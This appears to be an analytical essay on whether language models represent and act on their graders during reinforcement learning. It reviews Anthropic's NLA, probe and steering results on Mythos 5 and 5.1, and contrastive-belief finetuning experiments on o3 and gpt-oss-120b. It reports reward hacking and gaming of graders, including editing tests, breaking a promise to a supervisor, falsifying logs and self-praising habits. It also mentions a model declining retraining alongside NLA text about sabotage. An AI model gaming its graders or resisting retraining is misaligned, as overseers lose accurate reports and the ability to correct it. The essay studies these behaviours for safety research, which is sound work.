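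Separating episodes by length matters because their length shifted during training, and long episodes mention graders more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones mention a grader. If the share of long episodes grows from 30% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 32% to 48%, even though the model is no more likely to mention a grader in an episode of a given length.

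Despite the high starting rate, Anthropic doesn't think that most of the flagged transcripts show the model exploiting its graders. A separate classifier looked for cheating that earned reward, such as obtaining hidden tests or reference solutions, in a large family of agentic coding environments. It found this in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. As with o3, reasoning about graders was common where successful cheating was rare, though this classifier wouldn't catch a model that writes in a style that the grader scores highly.

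On matched tasks from 16 coding environments, chosen because grader awareness was high in them, Claude Opus 5 mentioned graders about as often as Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that in simulated conversations designed to expose bad behavior, Opus 5 reasoned about how to please the grader significantly less than the other models compared. Both results can be true, since mentioning a grader isn't the same as trying to please it and coding tasks in training differ from simulated conversations. But either result alone would give the wrong idea of how much Opus 5 thinks about graders. The problems that turned up in training, according to the card, included attempts to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of doing the requested task.

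### What could reconcile the results

The difference between verbalized and unverbalized awareness is an obvious possible explanation. Most of the growth in Mythos 5 was in awareness that the model didn't write down, and this kind could also have grown in Mythos 5.1 while the written kind stayed level. This can't be the whole explanation, because flags from the monitor of written reasoning also rose in Mythos 5. However, that monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did, and it checked for invented instructions, which are only one sign of grader awareness.

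Another difference is that the tests of o3 used situations outside its training, while the rates for Mythos 5.1 come from its training tasks. A model might mention graders at a constant rate in training while gradually starting to mention them in new situations too. Repeating OpenAI's tests on checkpoints of Mythos 5.1 would show whether that happened.

A third possibility is that the models started from different points. Verbalized awareness of alignment tests in o3 was at 2% when OpenAI's measurements began, so it had plenty of room to grow. Mythos 5.1 mentioned graders in most long coding episodes before reinforcement learning had changed it much. Its training data ran to June 2026, by which time OpenAI had published its results on o3 and Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's unverbalized reasoning about graders. The data also included text generated by other models, which may have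 contained reasoning about graders. If Mythos 5.1 learned to mention graders from such text, reinforcement learning had little room to make it do so more often.

This explanation seems plausible and favors the reuse view, but nobody has shown where Mythos 5.1's habit came from. A ceiling on the rate probably doesn't explain the flat trend, since the rate also stayed flat in groups that started much lower.

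By the earlier formula, training should have made answers that mention a grader more common if they scored higher than the rest. Their rate stayed flat, which suggests that mentioning the grader brought little advantage on average, or that some other pressure canceled the advantage. In the high-risk environments for Mythos 5, by contrast, part of the reward did depend on grader awareness, according to steering experiments.

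A better test would have every snapshot read the same transcripts, starting with the network before reinforcement learning. When each snapshot writes its own transcripts, a change in awareness may only reflect a change in what the model writes. With fixed text, a grader representation that is already strong in the earliest network would support the reuse view, and one that appears only later would support the claim that training instills it. Researchers would also have to check that their tools work equally well on each snapshot. An NLA trained on a late snapshot may describe an early one less accurately, which could create a trend even if the representation didn't change.

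### How reliable the instruments are

Some of the details an NLA invents would be hard to catch. The card for Mythos 5 describes a transcript in which the model was supposed to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one tool call. The NLA's text suggested that the model thought it had almost run out of tokens, though a counter showed 2.43 million remaining. Anthropic takes this as a sign of a mistaken association inside the model, but the evidence would look the same if the NLA had invented the token shortage.

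In another transcript, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining, while the NLA's text mentioned sabotage and described the company as an adversary. Anthropic cautions that the subject of the conversation may have led the NLA to produce these ideas even if the model hadn't adopted them. Similarly, a transcript that looks like a coding test might lead the NLA to mention a grader whether or not the model represents one.

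Sampling makes this more serious. If the NLA's text mentions a grader at a share $q$ of tokens, independently at each one, the chance of at least one mention among 50 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

If the NLA's output falsely mentioned a grader at one token in 200, about 22% of transcripts would contain a false mention, close to the 24% counted as aware in high-risk environments. The second reading by a Claude model is meant to discard such cases, and it appears to do so to some extent, since only 3% of transcripts from low-risk environments counted as aware. If false mentions were equally common everywhere, they could explain at most 3 of the 24 percentage points, but they could explain more if the NLA produces them more often for text that looks like a test.

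The same formula shows how much the method can miss. If the model thinks about its grader at one token in a hundred, 50 tokens will include such a thought only about 40% of the time. If it does so at one token in ten, as in the case of the deleted test file, 50 tokens will almost always include one.

SAEs haven't confirmed the NLA's findings. In the deleted-file case, Anthropic found an SAE feature related to knowingly breaking a rule but none for grader awareness. It was inclined to trust the NLA anyway because the NLA's text mentioned grading at so many tokens. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens from one transcript share a context, and an error in interpreting that context may recur at every token. The SAE method failed again on Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that its SAEs may lack the relevant features or that its way of interpreting features is inadequate,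 perhaps because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. Marks and colleagues did find SAE features for reward models in Haiku, but they had trained Haiku on half a million documents about reward models.

A probe direction built from a few sentences can capture more than the intended meaning. Anthropic reports that one of its directions for evaluation awareness, which contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, may also make the model friendlier and more conversational. The directions for grader awareness come from similar pairs of sentences.

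Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness on transcripts of simulated conversations with Mythos 5: an NLA, probes, and the model's own estimate, given afterward, of how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three distinguished tests from real use and were higher for scenarios that looked more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly across individual transcripts. They differed most on tests built from real coding sessions, which the probes scored like real use but the NLA did not. The three may capture different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be inaccurate.

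A weak correlation is less damaging to the trends than it may seem. Suppose two measures track the same quantity with independent errors, and a share $\rho_1$ of the variance in one and $\rho_2$ in the other reflects that quantity. Their correlation is then

$$r = \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

If 20% of the variance in each measure is real, the two correlate at only 0.2. Averages over thousands of transcripts would still be accurate if the errors were independent, because independent errors cancel out. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and an NLA that detects graders in anything resembling a test would make such errors. The NLA and the probes agree on average grader awareness, which rules out random noise better than it rules out a shared bias.

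Counts of written mentions avoid these problems but miss whatever the model doesn't write. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* (2026) raises this objection to monitoring written reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's evaluator models come mostly from the same family as the models they evaluate, so they may share the same assumptions. This concern also applies to the later system cards, in which one Claude model judged another's transcripts. Counts can also disagree. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being in a test more often than other recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic trusted its own result. The rate rose again in Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic found a lower rate in Opus 5 than in the comparison models and couldn't say why.

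Mowshowitz infers from the NLA results that Mythos 5 learned not to verbalize its awareness of graders. The snapshots don't support this well, because written signs of awareness became more common over training. A model can also leave a thought unwritten without having learned to hide it, since its activations always contain more information than the next few words require. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz argues that a model deliberately keeping such thoughts out of its reasoning would be worse than one constantly writing about the grader. If training taught a model to hide these thoughts, grader awareness would appear to fall when measured by monitoring its written reasoning.

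## Whether grader representations drive behavior

A model could represent its grader more and more often during training without the representation affecting its behavior. Suppose a coding model has learned to describe small decisions as judgment calls because its grader rewarded that, and has separately learned to recognize graded tasks. A probe would find the grader representation on the same tasks where the habit appears, even if removing the representation would leave the habit unchanged. Alternatively, the model may describe its decisions that way because it represents a grader that rewards it. Only an intervention test can show which is true. OpenAI and Apollo Research have run such tests by changing what models believe about graders, and Anthropic has done so by steering a model's activations.

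Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is a strategy for getting high reward, and reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped is hacking, but it may do so out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may never hack, for instance if it believes its graders catch cheating. That would fit o3, which rarely hacked successfully even as it reasoned about reward more often. The definition covers models that seek a grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as keeping developers from modifying them.

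### Why one instilled belief is not enough

The easiest experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. A late checkpoint of o3 did the same in a similar test, after reasoning that it should satisfy the grader.

But a capable model may recognize a setup like this as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the user's message set a grader's preferred coding style against another authority's, GPT-5.5 leaned toward the grader by 19 percentage points against one rival and by 40 against another. After the researchers added a short label that mentioned a subtle bug, it leaned away from the grader by 9 and 5 points.

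Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model's weights with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. Marks and colleagues had used SDF to teach Haiku about the biases of reward models.

The effect of a single belief of this kind is still hard to interpret. Suppose the documents convince a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the thousands of documents about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them.

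In their early experiments, the researchers ran into the problem of inferred preferences, which they call belief transfer. They trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the company's leadership, then trained it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want it to comply with the regulation, and wrote comprehensions. Versions trained to please users or graders reasoned similarly. Each model's style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please.

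### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The solution was to make the preferences conflict. The researchers train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers for-loops. They train another copy on documents in which these preferences are the other way round. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the rival authority, $f$ a feature such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its opposite. Højmark and colleagues then define

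$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

In a hypothetical example, the copy whose grader favors comprehensions writes them in 70% of its answers, and the copy whose grader favors for-loops writes comprehensions in 45%. The gap is 25 points in the direction of the grader's preference. A general tendency to write comprehensions would raise both rates and cancel out, as would any effect of having read so much about ways to build lists. If the model followed the leadership instead, the gap would be −25. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model might ignore both authorities, give them equal weight, or fail to recall the documents while coding.

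A model that nearly always writes comprehensions has little room to write more of them, so the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds. The gap between 95% and 99% is 4 percentage points, or 1.65 in log-odds, while the 20-point gap between 50% and 70% is only 0.85 in log-odds.

Each side of the conflict had about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, company memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers matched the two sides in length and kept them similar in tone. Besides comprehensions, the neutral choices were whether code uses single or double quotation marks and whether it handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little need to take it into account.

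The documents describe what each authority wants, and the researchers checked that they don't describe AI models acting on those preferences. This makes imitation a less likely explanation than it was for Haiku. The conflict also removes the main weakness of Hoffend's prompts, which let a model satisfy everyone.

The design is close to the announced reversal, which would best test the view that a system need not represent anything. A policy that follows a fixed habit should behave the same in both copies, and one that relies on a list of triggers should have none for an invented memo about quotation marks.

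### The rise over o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the part of o3's reinforcement learning when its metagaming increased, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every feature and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers measured only the style of the code.

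On average, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities moved in the grader's favor during training, while the gaps among those three changed much less. The table shows the estimated probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Authorities in conflict | All 14 sets | Short Python tasks | Ethical dilemmas | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
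| Grader and users | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 0.658 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.806 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.598 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.172 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 | 0.430 | 0.485 | 0.742 |
| Leadership and EU law | 0.835 | 0.092 | 0.527 | 0.820 |

The rise is clear overall, but the grader's advantage over users probably shrank on the ethical dilemmas, and the evidence for any rise on agentic coding is weak.

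The probabilities also overstate how certain the result is, because they account only for chance variation in the copies' answers. Each copy comes from a single training run, and all 14 sets of tasks use the same copies, so averaging over tasks doesn't remove chance differences in finetuning. When the researchers repeated one finetuning of a smaller model five times, its rates varied by up to 6 points, even though any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. Still, 18 of the copies at each checkpoint involved the grader, and chance differences in finetuning are unlikely to explain its advantage over all three rivals.

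Højmark and colleagues conclude from the flatter gaps between other authorities that the change is specific to the grader. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose each belief shifts the log-odds of feature $f$ by a fixed weight, $w_G$ for the grader and $w_D$ for the rival, toward whatever that authority prefers. If $b$ is the model's own leaning, the log-odds are $b + w_G - w_D$ in one copy and $b - w_G + w_D$ in the other, so the gap is

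$$2\,(w_G - w_D)$$

If the weights are 0.5 for the grader and 0.1 each for users and leadership, the gap between the grader and users is 0.8 and the gap between users and leadership is zero. If training doubles every weight, the first gap doubles to 1.6 and the second stays at zero. So o3 may have become more responsive to every authority in the documents, and the grader's gap would have grown only because its weight was already larger before training. Beliefs about the grader would still have gained influence over behavior, but so would beliefs about the other authorities.

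### Promises and false reports

Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tried the method on honesty. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, a model has to promise a supervisor never to use a tool that it needs to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in order to finish the task.

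| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in Log Falsification, the test where a model can avoid a penalty by reporting false values.

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion. The gap between the two copies therefore comes almost entirely from the one that believed the grader rewards honesty. That copy mostly kept its promise, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In a transcript the researchers selected, one copy recalled that the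 leadership treats any lie as a failure, but reasoned that its answers usually pass if the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it.

The honesty documents describe agents that face a constraint and what those agents get rewarded for. This is fairly close to the situation in the test, so these documents may give the model more to imitate than the coding-style documents do. But both checkpoints were given the same kind of documents, so imitation would explain the results only if the late checkpoint was much more likely to imitate the agents that the grader rewards.

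### Models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 tries to please, so the researchers also tested the method on models where they had a good idea of the answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favored the authority it had learned to please. For example, on comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap between the grader and users, in the grader's favor.

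The version trained to please users was less convincing, because it leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three sets of tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the version rather than the method, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader and partly because this version had learned its aim least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. But in held-out tasks where it had to act, it chose what users wanted 72% of the time, about as often as the others followed their own authorities. The original model's lean is the stronger explanation, since training moved the gap toward users on all four sets of tasks.

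Two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on coding problems that the models could pass by editing the tests. The table shows the average grader gap on comprehensions, in percentage points.

| Model | Before training to hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

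The difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it builds lists. At least in gpt-oss-120b, training on one kind of exploit seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to do what graders like. The original model already had a grader gap of 33 points, so a released model can have a sizable gap before anyone trains it to hack.

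### Whether the documents create what they measure

The experiments show how o3 acts on a belief about a grader, but they can't show what it believed about its graders beforehand, because the finetuning creates the belief. A more serious problem is that the documents might also teach the model to care about graders. In one, for example, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise, and code that uses them passes 96% of quality checks. If such documents are more persuasive than those about users or leadership, they would widen the gap at every checkpoint. But they can't by themselves explain a rise over training, because every checkpoint is finetuned on the same documents.

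Later checkpoints could still respond to the documents differently, perhaps by finding claims about graders more believable. When the researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were on a 20-point scale, the late one gave ratings 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for all four authorities. They also searched about 21,000 of the o3 copies' answers for suspicion that someone had planted the information, and found none. Neither check would detect doubts that the model didn't express, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

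Memory is a more plausible alternative explanation. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while coding. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on the ten tasks with a moral conflict, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's gaps still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, so the comparison uses few answers, and they may be unusual.

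Even if better recall explains part of the rise, the result is still evidence about whether the representation drives behavior, because the checkpoints had learned the grader's preference about equally well but differed in how often they used it. That explanation does weaken the claim that o3 favors its grader's preferences over its developers'. On the four sets of general coding tasks, its reasoning almost never mentioned the preferences of users, leadership or the EU. If the model recalled only the grader's preference, it didn't weigh that preference against anyone else's. The transcript with the broken promise is clearer evidence of a choice, because there the model recalled both sides' preferences.

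A model may also represent the grader while coding because graders and coding are closely related concepts, and this association may strengthen as the model becomes a better programmer. The researchers suggest testing this by comparing the grader with PEP 8, the official Python style guide, but haven't done so. They point out that the grader's gap also grew on tasks about moral conflicts, though those tasks still required writing code.

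Finetuning can change more than the intended belief. The versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please one authority followed it in 67 to 72% of held-out tasks before finetuning on the documents and in 37 to 46% afterward. The gpt-oss-120b hacker edited test files in 2% of runs after finetuning on the documents, no more often than the original model. It still made an impossible test pass in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model. The measurements therefore describe somewhat altered models and may not apply to the models as they were before this finetuning.

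Stating the preferences in the prompt, a simpler method, didn't show the same trend. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the early o3 checkpoint had larger grader gaps than the late one. When they were in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap against leadership stayed at about 50. The researchers think the late checkpoint's reasoning about being in a test distorted these results, and that checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general. This explanation is plausible, especially given how easily GPT-5.5's results changed sign. But the researchers trust the documents over the prompts partly because the documents produced the rise they expected, so the rise is weaker evidence for the method. They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before getting reliable results.

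### Steering against grader awareness

Anthropic intervened on activations directly, using the version of Mythos 5 in which it had found grader awareness growing. The researchers built steering directions in the same way as their probes, by comparing "The Assistant is writing code:" with three longer sentences. These placed the Assistant in training and added one of the following:

- a grader will score the work
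- the Assistant is exploiting a language model that judges it
- the Assistant is using a style that explicitly exploits such a judge

Each comparison gives a direction $v_\ell$ at every layer $\ell$ of the network. As the model wrote, the researchers pushed its activations $h_\ell$ away from grader awareness:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell - \alpha\, v_\ell$$

They scale the directions so that $\alpha = 1$ is a push about as large as a typical activation in the middle of the network. Their experiments on evaluation awareness used the same method with $\alpha = 0.01$. A push this small barely affects text quality, although the pushes can add up because one is applied at every layer. As a control, they built another direction from the difference between a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

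They steered the model against grader awareness in a random sample of the coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, and counted three common habits in the text it wrote for users: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, praising its own conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering made all three less common. It also lowered the part of the reward that graders gave for behavior, and the direction built from the most specific sentence, about a style that exploits the judge, lowered it most.

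This is decent evidence that something related to grader awareness helps produce the habits, and that the habits earn reward. But the effects seem mostly superficial. Anthropic found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on the content or implementation of its solutions, though the researchers didn't measure this systematically. They also saw no large increase in misaligned behavior.

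Anthropic had two worries about grader awareness. One is that behavior which depends on it won't carry over from training to real use, where grader awareness is much less common. The steering results give some support to this. The other is that grader awareness could teach a model to exploit success criteria in general. These experiments don't directly test that, but Anthropic suggests doing so by steering toward grader awareness and checking whether the model cheats more.

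### What the steering directions contain

Like the probes, these directions may also represent other concepts. All three of the longer sentences mention training, for example, so pushing against their directions probably also makes a task seem less like training. A model with a simple trigger, such as "in tasks that look like training, declare that you followed the instructions", would then stop making that declaration, even if it had never represented what its grader rewards. Two of the sentences also mention exploiting a judge, and suppressing the idea of misconduct might make a model less likely to mention its own good conduct.

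A sentence about trains is a poor control for either possibility. A better control would be the direction derived from "The Assistant is writing code in a training episode:", which mentions training but not grading. Anthropic used this sentence for its probes but not for steering. If suppressing that direction reduced the habits just as much, the habits would depend little on the model's representation of the grader. The larger fall in reward from suppressing the most specific direction is some evidence against this, but that direction may have had a stronger effect on the model in general.

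One control may also be too few. In the experiments on evaluation awareness, Anthropic used five control directions built from unrelated pairs of sentences. Some affected misaligned behavior about as much as the most effective direction built to capture evaluation awareness. Steering with a meaningless direction can evidently change behavior even at low strength, so a steering result is more convincing when its effect clearly exceeds those of many such directions.

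### Prompts that look like deployment

Anthropic's next experiment more directly supports the view that triggers produce the habits. The researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software setup that real users have. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly.

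A modest fall in awareness can't explain a large fall in the habits if awareness works like a switch. Let $A$ be the share of transcripts with grader awareness, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be how often a habit appears with and without it. If the edits affect the habit only by changing $A$, the change in its overall rate is

$$\Delta H = (p_1 - p_0)\,\Delta A$$

Suppose the habit appears in 60% of transcripts with awareness and 20% of those without it, and the edits reduce awareness from 24% of transcripts to 18%. The habit would then become only 2.4 percentage points less common. Even if it appeared in every transcript with awareness and none without, it would fall by only 6 points. Any larger fall must have some other cause, such as wording that triggers the habit directly. Anthropic likewise concludes that other features of the training prompts affect these habits.

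But awareness may vary in degree, and the NLA method only counts whether a transcript shows it. The edits could have weakened the representation without removing it. They might also have changed how the model represented the grader. If it represented the grader as an ordinary user instead of a judge with a list of criteria, it might be less likely to declare that it followed instructions. Researchers could test this by steering toward grader awareness on the edited prompts. If the habits returned, that would suggest they depend on the representation's strength or content. If they didn't, the wording of the original prompts would be the more likely cause.

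### How much the model needs to know about the grader

A model needs very little information about a grader to act on a belief about it. In the coding-style experiments, thousands of documents stated the grader's preference outright, so the model only had to remember one fact and apply it. It didn't need to represent how the grader works, what else it prefers or which mistakes it misses. The agent at Yamin and colleagues' fork could also succeed by storing a single bit, but training had taught it what to do for each value. The o3 copies had no such training, so they must have had some general tendency to do what they believed a grader preferred.

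The motive behind that tendency is also unclear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers haven't defined reward-seeking carefully enough, and that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward itself. A large grader gap is consistent with any of them. A model motivated to score highly on its current task and a model motivated to avoid retraining would both use whichever quotation marks they expected the grader to favor. The two could behave very differently if a high score made retraining more likely.

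Researchers could test for a more detailed internal model of the grader by instilling a fact that implies a preference without stating it. For example, the documents might say that the grader reads only the first twenty lines of a program, without saying what code would score well. A language model that only retrieves graders' stated preferences would have nothing to act on, but one that can work out how this grader would score different programs should put its best code at the top and write the rest less carefully.
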